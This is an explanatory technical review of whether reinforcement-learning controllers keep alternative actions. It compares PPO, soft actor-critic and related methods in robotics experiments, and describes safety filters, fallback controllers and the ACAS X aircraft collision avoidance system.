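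They also ran both kinds of policy on a wheeled robot, which drove at 0.3 metres per second towards a square obstacle and had to stay at least 10 centimetres away from it. The smooth policy avoided the obstacle when the robot started well to the side, but collided when it started about 6 and 8 centimetres off centre. The policy with a jump avoided the obstacle from every starting point shown, including the exact centre. The central starting points differed slightly between the two policies and there were only a handful of runs, so the test illustrates the theorem more than it measures how often the problem occurs.

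None of this requires a random choice or a spare action. MUPO's controller always takes the same action at a given position, and it would still work if the policy gave 100% probability to left on one side of the line and 100% to right on the other. An ordinary categorical PPO policy can also switch this way, because its most probable action can change abruptly where the scores cross. The theorem is therefore an argument against a smooth output layer and doesn't show that collapse within each state is a problem.

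Randomness would not remove the difficulty in the ring-shaped case. Suppose the software had ten smooth policies and drew one at random at the start of each run. Each policy fails from at least one starting point. If those points differ, then instead of a certain crash from one starting point, there is a 10% chance of a crash from each of ten.

A jump can also cause problems when sensors are imprecise. Near the switching line, an error of a centimetre can change the chosen side, and a vehicle that reverses its decision at every step may go straight on. If the vehicle is exactly on the line and each reading is equally likely to fall on either side, five readings in a row agree only 6% of the time. Remembering the first decision, and changing it only if new information shows that the chosen side is blocked, would prevent these reversals.

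## What happened when conditions were changed after training

A controller can cope with changed conditions in several ways, and PPO's collapse removes only one of them. Suppose a vehicle normally passes an obstacle on the left, and a fallen tree now blocks that side. The policy might still assign a useful probability to going right from the same state, which is what collapse prevents. The engineer might have stored several complete policies, each with one action per state, and switch to another when the first fails. The vehicle might already steer wide enough to miss the tree. Or it might crash, then adapt quickly when training resumes.

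When a policy that could go left or right from a state collapses to always going left, the only thing it directly loses is the chance of going right from that state. It can still leave a wide safety margin, be one of several stored policies, or retrain quickly. How to interpret an experiment therefore depends on whether the agent had only one attempt after the conditions changed, could try again, or could go back to training.

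### New obstacles and shifted objects

The main theoretical argument that spread-out policies withstand change concerns maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which maximises reward plus policy entropy over the whole episode:

$$J(\pi;p,r)=\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)+\alpha H(s_t)\right]$$

Here $p$ is the set of odds for what follows each action, and $\alpha$ is the weight on entropy. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved a guarantee for other odds $\tilde p$, taking $\alpha=1$:

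$$\min_{\tilde p}\ J(\pi;\tilde p,r)\ \ge\ T\exp\left(J(\pi;p,\bar r)\right)$$

A policy that scores well on the right-hand side under the training odds also does well under the worst $\tilde p$ on a certain list. But the right-hand side contains a different, more pessimistic reward:

$$\bar r=\frac1T\log r(s_t,a_t)+H(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

The last term is the entropy of the next state, which is constant if the environment is equally random everywhere. Eysenbach and Levine stress that maximum-entropy training is not robust with respect to the reward it uses, so an engineer who wants the guarantee for $r$ has to train on $\bar r$.

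In an equally random one-step task, $\bar r$ is $\log r$ plus a constant, and the logarithm makes the optimal policy choose each action in proportion to its reward. If left earns 1, right 0.95 and a crash 0.1, the policy goes left 49% of the time and right 46%, so it keeps the alternative, but it also crashes 5% of the time under normal conditions. The theorem requires every reward to be positive, so an engineer can't make crashes rarer by giving them a negative reward.

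The list contains the odds whose average divergence from the training odds stays within a limit. Along one run, the divergence is

$$\sum_t\log\iint\frac{p(s'\mid s_t,a)}{\tilde p(s'\mid s_t,a)}\,da\,ds'$$

For discrete actions, the limit is at least the policy's total entropy over the episode, so a larger entropy weight extends the guarantee. The guarantee covers routes that become less reliable, but if a working route becomes completely impassable, $\tilde p$ is zero where $p$ was not, so the divergence is infinite and the guarantee no longer applies.

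Eysenbach and Levine's experiments went beyond the theorem by changing the conditions after training. A simulated robot learned to push a puck to a goal on an empty table, and then they added a barrier. They compared soft actor-critic (SAC), the standard maximum-entropy method, with TD3, which learns one fixed action per state. TD3 always used the same route and almost always hit the barrier, while SAC used many routes and often got past. Neither policy was retrained, so SAC's advantage came from the variety already in its policy. Like the robot with two corridors, however, SAC succeeded only when it happened to take an open route.

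Another test shows that it matters where a policy acts randomly. An agent had to cross a plane without entering penalized regions near the start, then get past an L-shaped obstacle that was absent during training. SAC's policy was nearly deterministic beside the penalized regions and more varied after them, and it often got around the obstacle. The standard policy always hit the obstacle. Adding equal noise to all of the standard policy's actions also got the agent past the obstacle, but pushed it into the penalized regions.

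Two more tests moved an object. When the researchers shifted the puck after 20 steps, only the policy with the largest entropy weight coped with the bigger shifts. In a peg-insertion task, they searched for the hole position that was worst for each policy. Both methods succeeded nearly every time with small shifts. Only SAC still succeeded at 1.5 and 2 centimetres, and neither succeeded beyond that.

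Alternative actions may matter less to the peg result than to the barrier result. A policy that acts more randomly in training visits more positions, so it learns what to do from more of them. It would keep that knowledge if the operator turned off the randomness. Running the trained SAC policy with only its mean action would have separated the effect of this broader training from the effect of keeping alternatives. None of these tests included PPO.

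### Five ways to run

Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, did turn off the randomness. Their method, SMERL, stores a small set of whole behaviours in one network. The software draws a code $z$ at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end. A classifier tries to identify the code from the states the agent visits, and the agent earns extra reward when it succeeds:

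$$r_{\text{SMERL}}=r+\lambda\,\mathbf 1\{R_z\ge R^{*}-\varepsilon\}\left[\log q(z\mid s)-\log p(z)\right]$$

The term in square brackets, weighted by $\lambda$, compares the classifier's probability for the correct code with how often the software draws that code, as in the measure of Longhini and colleagues. The indicator adds this extra reward only when the return $R_z$ of that behaviour is within $\varepsilon$ of the best known return $R^*$, so the agent is not rewarded for being different until it can do the task.

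Kumar and colleagues first trained six codes to cross an open square to a goal. SMERL learned distinct paths, while nearly all of ordinary SAC's paths went straight to the goal. SAC's entropy term did not preserve different routes here, although it had in the puck experiment. This fits Eysenbach and Levine's finding that robustness appears only at relatively large entropy weights.

The main experiments used three simulated running robots and five codes. After training in normal conditions, the researchers put an obstacle in the robot's way, pushed one of its joints or switched off some of its motors. They ran each behaviour once in the new conditions and chose the one with the highest return. Every behaviour used its mean action, which they say did not make any method worse. SMERL was at least as robust as SAC with one or five codes in every combination of robot and change, but all methods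 failed when the changes were large.

This table shows how much the choice of behaviour contributed. For one training run per robot, it compares the score in each new condition of the behaviour that was best in training with the highest score among the five behaviours.

| Robot and change | Best behaviour from training | Best of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, obstacle height 0.5 | −68.5 | −68.5 |
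| Cheetah, force 300 | −424.1 | −222.7 |
| Cheetah, force 500 | −669.5 | −283.7 |
| Walker, obstacle height 0.4 | 500.4 | 613.5 |
| Walker, force 50 | 787.6 | 787.6 |
| Walker, force 90 | 34.6 | 122.2 |

Switching behaviours helped the cheetah a great deal at forces of 300 and 500. At 500, the best behaviour was the one that had done worst in training, so keeping only the top scorer would have discarded it. With obstacles, the cheetah's best behaviour from training remained the best at every height in the table's source data, up to 0.5. Switching therefore gained nothing, and any advantage of SMERL over SAC in that run must have come from the behaviour it had learned. The researchers had also tuned SMERL and two of its rivals on one of the cheetah's obstacle tests.

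Kumar and colleagues describe which changes SMERL should handle. The best policy for the new conditions must have been nearly optimal in training, and it must follow the same paths under the new conditions as it did in training. This includes a small obstacle on one of two similar routes, but not a loss of grip on every route. Their proof also requires at least as many codes as there are near-optimal deterministic policies. If ten states each offer two equally good actions, there are at least 1,024 such policies, so five codes can cover only a small fraction of them.

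The need for trials is a more serious limit for safety. If only one of the five behaviours avoids a new obstacle, the robot crashes four times while finding it. Those crashes do little harm in simulation, but an aircraft in a conflict cannot make repeated attempts. SMERL would suit an aircraft controller only with another way to choose the behaviour, such as a sensor or a model that predicts the result of each. The comparison did not include PPO, but PPO's collapse to one action per state would not prevent this approach, because each code could produce its own policy with one action per state.

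### Damaged motors and joints

A fault in the machine is a harder test of alternative behaviours than an obstacle because it can defeat all of them at once. In SMERL's motor tests, four of the cheetah's six motors stopped for up to 100 steps. As in the obstacle tests, a behaviour was selected after one trial of each. SMERL again held up better than SAC. On the walker, however, a simpler method that always added the classifier's reward, even when the behaviour was performing badly, did better.

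A much larger set of behaviours can make this kind of search practical on a real machine. *A Study of the Efficacy of Generative Flow Networks for Robotics* (Sufiyan, Golestan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Cully and colleagues gave a six-legged robot a map of 13,000 gaits, each with a predicted performance. After damage, the robot tried the most promising gait, revised its predictions and repeated this until one gait reached 90% of the best remaining prediction. It typically needed 3 to 10 trials, and about 66 seconds on average across four kinds of damage. The robot still had to fail a few times, which is usually acceptable for a walking robot.

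Sufiyan and colleagues themselves studied retraining. Their robot is a simulated arm with two joints that must move its fingertip to a target. They trained each algorithm for 10 million steps with a healthy arm, introduced one of four faults and continued training:

| Fault | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted second joint | 3 radians either way | 1 radian either way |
| Increased friction-like damping | 1 | 5 |
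| Weakened motor | 200 | 100 |
| Bent second link | straight | bent by 45 degrees |

One study compared PPO, SAC and two other standard algorithms with a CFlowNet, a generative flow network for continuous actions. At each step, the CFlowNet draws random candidate actions, estimates a value called the flow for each, and picks one with probability proportional to its flow. Over ten runs per experiment, the CFlowNet adapted significantly faster than the other algorithms and finished with comparable performance.

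An earlier comparison suggests that the two kinds of policy did differ in variety. In the original CFlowNets study (by a different Li et al. from the air-traffic study), each algorithm generated 10,000 paths. After discarding near-duplicates, the researchers found one successful path from PPO and thousands from the CFlowNet.

This variety does not necessarily explain the faster recovery. The restricted joint is the fault most like a blocked route, because a two-joint arm can usually reach a target with its elbow bent either way. But the two postures bend the elbow by the same angle in opposite directions, and the fault cuts the range equally on both sides, so it rules out both postures or neither. Damping, a weak motor and a bent link also change the result of nearly every action. The network had to learn new movements, and broad experience may have helped.

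Stored data may also have helped. After the fault, the researchers carried over the contents of each algorithm's memory as well as its network. Standard PPO discards each batch after using it, so it has no long record of past movements.

Retraining also happens on a much longer time scale than an emergency. An episode has 50 steps, and the researchers evaluated the policies every 5,000 steps, so they first measured progress after 100 episodes. They also assumed that another system had already detected and diagnosed the fault. Fast retraining is useful for a factory robot that can stop work for an hour, but it cannot replace an alternative action that a controller needs immediately.

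### Noise on the executed action

An execution deviation can be as simple as a small random error in every movement. Tayal, Tayal and Prakash (2026), in *EpiFlow*, tested this with a policy that learns from a fixed set of recordings and never experiments for itself. Its main component estimates whether a given level of performance is compatible with safety:

$$\hat V(x,z)=\sup_\pi\min\left\{\sum_{k\ge0}\gamma^k r(x_k)-z,\ \min_{k\ge0}\gamma^k\ell(x_k)\right\}$$

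The function $\ell$ is negative in unsafe states, so $\hat V(x,z)$ is zero or more only if some policy can start from state $x$, earn a return of at least $z$ and never enter an unsafe state. The software finds the largest $z$ that meets this condition and trains a flow policy to choose actions based on that value while staying close to the recorded behaviour.

Tayal and colleagues then added Gaussian noise to every action, with a standard deviation of 5%, 10% or 20% of the largest allowed action. The policy had not been trained with such disturbances and was not retrained to handle them. The tasks were steering a boat around obstacles in a drifting current and controlling two simulated running robots with a speed limit. They ran 100 episodes at each noise level and repeated the experiment with five training seeds. Safety violations rose only slightly under small and moderate noise. Rewards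 fell more noticeably, but the loss was significant only at the highest levels.

No other method was tested under noise, so the result cannot show that a flow policy tolerates errors better than a Gaussian one. The running tasks are also a mild test of safety, because noise that spoils a robot's gait may slow it down and keep it under the speed limit.

The earlier steering example shows why keeping alternative actions has little to do with this sort of tolerance. The vehicle crashes if the steering it carries out lies between −0.7 and +0.7. If it always steers full right, at +1, it crashes 0.1% of the time when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and 6.7% of the time when it is 0.2. A policy that splits evenly between full left and full right has the same crash rates, because they depend on the distance between the chosen action and the dangerous range, which is the same on both sides.

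Comparisons without added noise suggest that the value estimate, $\hat V$, contributes to EpiFlow's safety. When Tayal and colleagues kept the flow policy but replaced $\hat V$ with an estimate from an earlier safety method, violations rose on seven of nine tasks. The choice of policy also mattered. On the boat task, the flow and diffusion versions had no violations, while a simpler policy that imitated the better recorded actions had an average cost of 18.6 per episode. The simpler policy also used a different training rule, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of an action distribution with several peaks.

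### A reward for entropy can favour the wrong state

*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows that entropy can do much more harm than the small loss of reward seen so far. This is because maximum-entropy training assigns high value to states where the agent is free to take any action, even if every action there ends badly.

The simplest example has two decisions, each a number between −1 and 1. In the first decision, a negative number leads to a good state and a positive one to a bad state. In the good state, any number between −0.1 and 0.1 earns +1, and any other number earns −20. In the bad state, every number earns −1. The agent should go to the good state and choose a number near zero.

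A policy that spreads its choices evenly over a continuous range of width $w$ has entropy $\log w$, which is negative when $w < 1$. In the good state, the policy has to stay almost entirely inside a range of width 0.2, while in the bad state it can use the full width of 2. With an entropy weight of 1, the two states compare as follows.

| | Good state | Bad state |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | +1.00 | −1.00 |
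| Entropy | −1.61 | +0.69 |
| Total | −0.61 | −0.31 |

After one step of discounting at 0.99, the totals are −0.603 for the good state and −0.304 for the bad state. The bad state's total is higher because its extra entropy, $\log 10$ or about 2.3, is larger than the good state's extra reward of 2. Better exploration or longer training would not remove this preference, because it follows from the objective itself.

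An ideal maximum-entropy policy would still go to the good state 43% of the time, because the two totals are close. But the SAC policy that Zhang and colleagues trained had a single peak, which settled in the middle of the bad half, so almost all its runs ended with the penalty. PPO, trained without an entropy bonus, learned to go to the good state.

The good state scores higher than the bad one when the weight $\alpha$ satisfies $\alpha\log10<2$, or $\alpha$ below about 0.87. Lowering the weight does not always remove the problem, because entropy accumulates over an episode. Suppose the good path needs five precise actions in a row, while the bad path lets the agent act freely for five steps before it receives the penalty. Even at a weight of 0.2, the weighted entropy difference is about 5 × 0.2 × 2.3 = 2.3, which exceeds 2, so the bad path again scores higher.

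This problem does not directly apply to PPO's usual entropy bonus. The bonus rewards randomness in the agent's actions at the states in the current batch, but PPO's value function predicts only the task reward. Earlier decisions are therefore not rewarded just for leading to states where the agent can act randomly.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that, in any task with continuous actions, they can insert extra states after a chosen decision so that the maximum-entropy optimum at that decision becomes any distribution they like, including the worst one. The ordinary optimal policy stays the same. The theorem shows that no entropy weight is safe for every task, but because the extra states are designed to mislead, it does not show how often real tasks contain something similar.

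### Where PPO did better than soft actor-critic

Zhang and colleagues trained PPO and SAC on simulated control tasks, with five random seeds each. PPO performed better on three of the tasks: driving a car along a curved track at high speed, flying a quadrotor by setting each rotor's speed, and making a four-legged robot walk. SAC learned the quadrotor task well with simplified physics but always failed with realistic physics.

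In one state where a mistake would be hard to undo, the car was about to leave the track. SAC steered further off course and kept moving forward, while PPO braked and steered back. A second value estimate, trained on SAC's own data without the entropy term, correctly preferred an action like PPO's. SAC's mistake therefore came from the entropy term, not from a lack of information in its data.

In the quadrotor task, SAC likewise gave too little upward thrust at a critical moment, while PPO increased the thrust. In both cases, as in the two-decision example, only a narrow range of actions keeps the machine under control.

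A test of this explanation used a modified version of SAC that compares the two value estimates in each state and ignores the entropy term where they differ too much. The table gives average scores, where higher is better. The hopper is a standard one-legged robot on which SAC does better than PPO.

| Version of SAC | Car | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed entropy weight of 0.2 | −2,004 | −475 | 3,484 |
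| Automatically adjusted weight | −1,552 | −667 | 2,572 |
| Entropy ignored where it misleads | −1,250 | −248 | 3,285 |

The modified version did better on both difficult tasks and lost little on the hopper. This is stronger evidence than the comparison with PPO, because the three versions differ in little besides how they treat entropy. The car's scores varied widely between seeds, with standard deviations of 600 to 900, so the improvement there is less certain. Automatic adjustment, which changes the entropy weight equally in all states, helped the car but not the quadrotor, and it did not bring SAC above PPO.

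These tests did not change conditions after training. They show that rewarding entropy to keep actions varied can encourage the agent to enter states with no way out, where spare actions are of little use. This is consistent with the air-traffic result, in which near-collisions became more common as the temperature rose.

SAC did better than PPO on a task much like the obstacle in the road. The agent starts in front of a wall and must reach a goal behind it. It can clear either end of the wall in a single move, but it also earns reward for getting closer to the goal, which favors moving straight ahead. PPO's mean action stayed in front of the wall while the spread of its actions shrank, so the agent stopped trying moves large enough to get around. SAC's entropy term kept the policy broad until it found an end of the wall. PPO lost both good actions during training and kept a poor one, so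 the entropy term prevented a failure that would have occurred even if conditions had stayed the same.

### Where PPO did worse, for a different reason

*PPO vs. SAC* (Fallahiarezoodar and Zhu, October 2026) seems at first to reverse the quadrotor result. Fallahiarezoodar and Zhu trained both algorithms to control a simulated two-armed space robot. Each arm has to bring its gripper within a centimetre of a target and within 15 degrees of the right heading, and both arms must hold these positions at the same time. They trained five policies with each algorithm for four million steps and ran each policy 100 times with its mean action. They also tested targets near the edge of the robot's reach, an area that training had left out.

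| | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Success on familiar targets | 78.6% | 7.4% |
| Success on unseen targets | 68.6% | 2.6% |
| Collisions on familiar targets | 4.2% | 6.4% |
| Collisions on unseen targets | 7.4% | 11.2% |

SAC kept 87% of its success rate on the unseen targets and PPO only 35%. But PPO could hardly do the task in familiar conditions and had not learned even one reliable way to do it, so this is weak evidence on whether losing an alternative made it fragile.

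PPO's average return was 1,424, about four times SAC's 347, even though it succeeded far less often. It had learned to hover near the targets and collect a reward of about 2.5 per step for being close. Finishing the task earned a single bonus of 300 and ended the episode. Both grippers came within 5 centimetres of their targets in about half of PPO's episodes, but both arms locked on in only 15%, compared with 80% for SAC.

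The difference in discounting does not seem to explain this. When Fallahiarezoodar and Zhu retrained PPO with SAC's discount factor of 0.97 instead of 0.99, it succeeded in 4% of episodes, compared with 10% for the same seed before. The lower factor should have made finishing clearly better than hovering. Hovering for a very long time is worth about 2.5/0.01 = 250 at 0.99, almost as much as the bonus, but only about 83 at 0.97.

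Other changes did not help either. One PPO run levelled off at 15–22% success after 16 million steps, and the best configuration succeeded only 1% of the time after 50 million. Removing the reward for hovering lowered SAC's success from 84% to 54% and PPO's from 10% to zero. Each check used a single seed, but together they make a simple fault in the settings less likely.

The researchers' explanation is that successes were too rare for PPO to learn from. Episodes last about 570 steps, so a 2,048-step recording from one copy of the simulator holds roughly four attempts. At a success rate of 7.4%, there is a 74% chance that all four fail. PPO uses a successful attempt for a few passes and then discards it, whereas SAC keeps the last million steps and can learn from the same success many times.

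PPO cannot reinforce an action that is missing from its batch. This sampling problem also eliminates alternatives, but here the missing action was the only good one. SAC's advantage may come largely from its replay buffer rather than its entropy term. Testing an off-policy method with the same buffer and no entropy term would help separate the two effects, but the study compared only PPO and SAC.

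The ranking likely reversed because mistakes are harder to recover from with the quadrotor than in this task. Both require precise actions, so the need for precision cannot explain the reversal. A gripper that misses its target can usually try again within the same episode, which may last 1,000 steps, while a quadrotor that gives too little thrust at a critical moment may never recover. Random variation gives the arms more chances to find the right position, but it can take the quadrotor out of the narrow range of states from which it can still fly.

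## Keeping alternatives outside the learned policy

Even when a policy gives nearly all probability to one action, other software in the controller can supply an alternative. It can rank the remaining actions, replan from the current state, correct an unsafe action, or hand control to a separate controller. If any of these works in time, the vehicle still has another option despite the collapsed policy, and the fifth premise of the robustness argument fails.

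### Ranking the remaining actions

The simplest design gives every action a value and takes the best one still available. Diffusion-AC discards forbidden actions in this way before choosing. Masking does the same to a softmax policy:

$$\pi_{\text{mask}}(a\mid s)=\frac{m(s,a)\,e^{z_a}}{\sum_b m(s,b)\,e^{z_b}}$$

Here $m(s,a)$ is 1 if the action is available and 0 if not. Suppose a collapsed policy goes left 99.9% of the time, right 0.09% and straight on 0.01%. If the mask removes left, the probability of going right rises to 90%. But if the policy had given straight on 0.09% and right 0.01%, the same mask would make the vehicle drive straight on into the obstacle 90% of the time.

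There is little reason to trust how a PPO policy ranks its rare actions, because PPO's updates hardly change those actions' scores and its value function rates states, not actions. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) describe a further problem in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*. When an action is useless in the states the policy visits, training lowers its score there and, through shared weights, in states the policy has not yet reached. In their example, an agent walks down a corridor towards a staircase, and by the time it arrives, "descend" has become very unlikely. For a simplified network, they prove that the action's probability falls exponentially as these updates accumulate. Training probably suppresses emergency manoeuvres in the same way, because they are useless in almost every training state.

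Masking during training prevents this, but the controller then depends on a correct mask at every step once deployed. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) reports that agents trained with masks still behaved usefully without them. Zabounidis and colleagues found that performance collapsed without masks on harder games. Training the network to predict valid actions mostly solved the problem, with scores of 43.2 using predicted masks and 43.9 using true ones.

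The software must therefore receive a list of unavailable actions before the next decision. Even then, the ranking can be wrong, because each action's value is calculated as if the policy will behave normally afterwards. Driving straight on for one more step may have a high value only because the policy would steer left at the next step. If left is still blocked then, that value is far too high.

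### Planning again at every step

A planner can avoid this error by comparing whole sequences of actions. In model predictive control, the software uses a model of the vehicle to predict where each sequence leads, carries out only the first action of the best one, and plans again from the resulting state. If the model includes the blockage, every sequence that goes left scores badly, and the planner can find the right-hand route without a stored preference for it.

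Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, learn both the model and a safety function $h(s)$, which is zero or more in states it classes as safe. Their planner discards any sequence that breaks this condition:

$$\mathbb E\left[h(s_{t+1})\right]\ \ge\ \kappa\,h(s_t)$$

With $\kappa=0.9$, the safety margin may shrink by at most 10% per step on average.

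They also derive an upper bound on the chance of leaving the safe region within a given number of steps. Suppose $h$ starts at 1 and varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.02 per step. Over 50 steps, the bound is below 0.01% if $\kappa=1$, but about 99% if $\kappa=0.9$, because by then the guaranteed margin has shrunk to 0.5% of its original size. Setting $\kappa=1$ gives a useful guarantee but forbids any plan expected to bring the vehicle closer to danger, which may rule out passing the obstacle at all.

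The planner needs information about the blockage while another route is still open. Kaypak and colleagues assume a sensor that labels nearby states as safe or unsafe. At 20 metres per second, every tenth of a second spent on sensing and planning uses up 2 of the 20 metres that the vehicle in the earlier example needs to clear an obstacle. Planning also fails if the model is wrong, for example because its training data included no icy roads, or if the danger lies beyond the last step it predicts.

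### Correcting an unsafe action

A safety filter lets the policy choose and changes the action only if it fails a check. Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, distinguish shields, which reject or replace actions that break a formal safety rule, from predictive filters, which use a model to find an action that keeps the system within its limits. A common choice is the permitted action closest to the policy's own:

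$$a_{\text{done}}=\arg\min_{a\in\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\ \lVert a-a_{\text{policy}}\rVert^2$$

In the earlier steering example, where any action between −0.7 and +0.7 hits the obstacle, the filter would change a proposed +0.5 to just over +0.7. If something also blocks the right, the only safe actions are between −1 and −0.7, and a filter that searches only near the proposed action will miss them.

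The filter has to predict the effects of each action within one control step, but the prediction must extend beyond the next step. A filter that checked only the next step would let the vehicle drive on until a collision was one step away, when no steering could prevent it. The set of safe actions must therefore exclude those that make a later collision unavoidable. A filter can also keep a vehicle safe but stuck, by stopping it in front of the obstacle every time the policy tries to drive on.

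### Handing over to another controller

A fallback controller, designed or trained separately from the policy, replaces the policy's action with its own. The switch has to happen while the vehicle is still in a state the fallback can handle.

Ju, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Continue, Abort, or Fall*, built such a system for humanoid robots doing flips. One policy performs the flip, another abandons it and tries to land the robot on its feet, and a third falls in a way that protects the head and hands. Fifty times a second, two other networks estimate the robot's chances of avoiding a fall over the next second if it continues and if it aborts. The robot continues if the estimate for continuing is above 0.2. Otherwise, it aborts if the estimate for aborting is above 0.87, and falls protectively if not. Within one flip, it can switch from continuing to aborting to falling, but never back.

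The researchers trained both backup policies from states recorded during disturbed flips, the kinds of states in which they would take over. Under the strongest disturbances, the flip policy succeeded in 15% of runs. The abort policy restored the stance in 62% of the cases it received, and the falling policy kept the head off the ground in 96%.

They then tested the whole system in simulation with random disturbances.

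| Controller | Flip completed | Head contact | Any fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip policy alone | 62.1% | 27.7% | 37.9% |
| Always abort after an alarm | 59.6% | 5.0% | 7.4% |
| Always fall protectively after an alarm | 59.6% | 2.0% | 40.4% |
| Full system | 59.6% | 1.6% | 26.1% |
| One network trained on flip and damage | 61.9% | 24.0% | 37.9% |
| Imitating network with least head contact | 56.3% | 10.1% | 42.3% |

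The full system cut head contact by 94% but completed 2.5 percentage points fewer flips. In a separate test, the alarm detected 91.7% of falls, with an average warning of 0.416 seconds, or about 21 control steps.

The table also shows that a cautious switching rule can fail to use a good alternative. A robot that always aborted after an alarm fell in 7.4% of runs, compared with 26.1% for the full system. So in roughly 19% of runs, the full system fell when aborting would have kept the robot upright. But the full system had a lower rate of head contact, 1.6% compared with 5.0%.

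The single networks are the most relevant comparison for this question. Those trained by imitation learned from an idealised version of the system that always switched to a behaviour that would succeed. According to Ju and colleagues, they learned the alternative behaviour, how to fall, but not when to give up the flip. Giving them memory of recent observations did not close the gap.

On a physical robot, the selected behaviour succeeded in 15 of 18 trials. The researchers had made the alarm more sensitive to produce more handovers, so this success rate is not an estimate of how often an ordinary flip would end safely.

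### Adding a fallback to PPO

Malaniya and colleagues test a different switching rule on trained PPO policies. Their fallback is a simple controller that is known to reach the goal eventually, though often inefficiently. At each step outside the goal region, the software uses the PPO policy if

$$\hat V(s_t)\ \ge\ V_{\text{best}}+\nu\quad\text{or}\quad U_t<\rho_t$$

and the fallback otherwise. $\hat V$ is PPO's value estimate, and $V_{\text{best}}$ is the stored value that it has to beat by at least $\nu$. $U_t$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and $\rho_t$ shrinks over time, so the software gradually stops using PPO without evidence of progress. Because the software caps the value estimate, it can improve by $\nu$ only a limited number of times. The fallback therefore ends up with permanent control, and the combined system inherits its guarantee of eventually reaching the goal.

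The next table shows results for well-trained PPO policies and the setting that the researchers recommend, over 100 trials each.

| Task and controller | Goal reached | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, PPO alone | 77% | −341 |
| Pendulum, fallback alone | 100% | −373 |
| Pendulum, combined | 100% | −203 |
| Cart and pole, PPO alone | 92% | −625 |
| Cart and pole, fallback alone | 100% | −763 |
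| Cart and pole, combined | 100% | −481 |

The fallback supplied about 85% of the actions in the combined system, but the remaining 15% from PPO raised the average return well above that of the fallback alone. Relying more on PPO was risky when the policy was poor. With a badly trained pendulum policy that never reached the goal on its own, the recommended setting succeeded in every trial, while two looser settings succeeded in 72% and 12% of trials. The guarantee sets no deadline, so failures to reach the goal within the 200-step trials do not contradict it.

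PPO also reached 100% on both tasks without a separate fallback when it was trained long enough with an explicit penalty for missing the goal. Its returns were lower than the combined system's, however.

The switching rule takes less than 0.3 milliseconds per step. It checks for progress but does not check for danger, and Malaniya and colleagues say their results do not establish collision avoidance. If a fallen tree blocks the fallback's route, the assumption behind the guarantee no longer holds.

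### Aircraft that have to choose together

ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It succeeds TCAS, which regulators require on large passenger and cargo aircraft. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the International Civil Aviation Organization ratified the version for transport aircraft in November 2022.

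*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes a system that ranks actions by expected cost. A computer calculates the expected cost of each instruction in advance, and every second the aircraft looks up the instruction with the lowest expected cost. *Optimized Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2013) describes a version that assigns a cost of 1 to a near-collision, 0.0025 to an alert and 0.008 to a reversal between climbing and descending. An infinite cost acts as a mask, for example on instructions to descend close to the ground. The system keeps a value for every alternative and never chooses at random, because a fixed order settles ties.

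Random choice would be dangerous here because two aircraft have to choose different directions. If each independently climbed or descended with equal probability, they would choose the same direction half the time. ACAS X instead sends the other aircraft a message such as "do not climb". If both choose the same direction at once, the aircraft with the lower identification number keeps its choice and the other has to change.

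Asmar and Kochenderfer simulated half a million encounters between two equipped aircraft. Without coordination, the risk of a near-collision was 4.9% of what it would have been with no system. Basic coordination reduced this to 1.1%, and the full set of rules to 0.33%.

Some of that gain came from restricting reversals of earlier instructions. The simulation assumes that pilots take 3 seconds to respond to a changed instruction. An aircraft climbing at 1,500 feet per minute that is told to descend keeps climbing for those 3 seconds, then takes almost 5 more to descend at the same rate. It returns to the altitude where it received the order after about 11 seconds. In one simulated encounter, repeated reversals left the aircraft 15 feet apart vertically. When the higher-priority aircraft had to choose a direction compatible with the one the other had already chosen, they passed 340 feet apart.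 In another encounter, a temporary ban on reversals at close range increased the separation from 35 to 385 feet.

The ban cut the relative risk from 0.59% to 0.33% when both pilots followed their instructions, but raised it from 2.5% to 2.9% when the pilot of the lower-priority aircraft ignored them. Before the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, TCAS told one aircraft to climb and the other to descend, but the pilot told to climb descended on an air traffic controller's instructions. Kochenderfer and colleagues say that reversing the other aircraft's instruction would have prevented the collision.

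Ranking actions becomes less reliable with more aircraft, because ACAS X calculates its costs for one intruder at a time. Asmar and Kochenderfer give an example in which climbing has a cost of 11 for one intruder and 0 for another, while descending has costs of 7 and 8. Adding the costs favours climbing, but comparing each action's highest cost favours descending. *Towards Scalable Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspaces with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Roux, Perotto and Picard, 2025) tested the official rule for unmanned aircraft, which adds the costs, in a simplified two-dimensional simulation. With two aircraft there were no collisions, but with more than three the rule did worse than turning at random.

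### Switching and commitment

A policy that keeps sampling among modes during operation can run out of time to complete any of them. The vehicle in the earlier example has one second to move 2 metres sideways, which takes constant acceleration in one direction. If it chooses left or right at random ten times a second, with equal probability, it clears the obstacle only when all ten choices agree, which happens on average once in 512 attempts. This is an extreme case, because a trained policy would usually start to favour the side it had drifted towards, but any change of direction uses up some of that second.

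Frequent changes also make a controller hard for people to work with. Kochenderfer and colleagues warn that reversals can confuse pilots or make them distrust the system if the need to reverse is not obvious. False alarms may likewise lead pilots to ignore alerts, according to Kuchar and Drumm (2007) in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*. A fallback that takes over too readily could therefore make real emergencies more dangerous.

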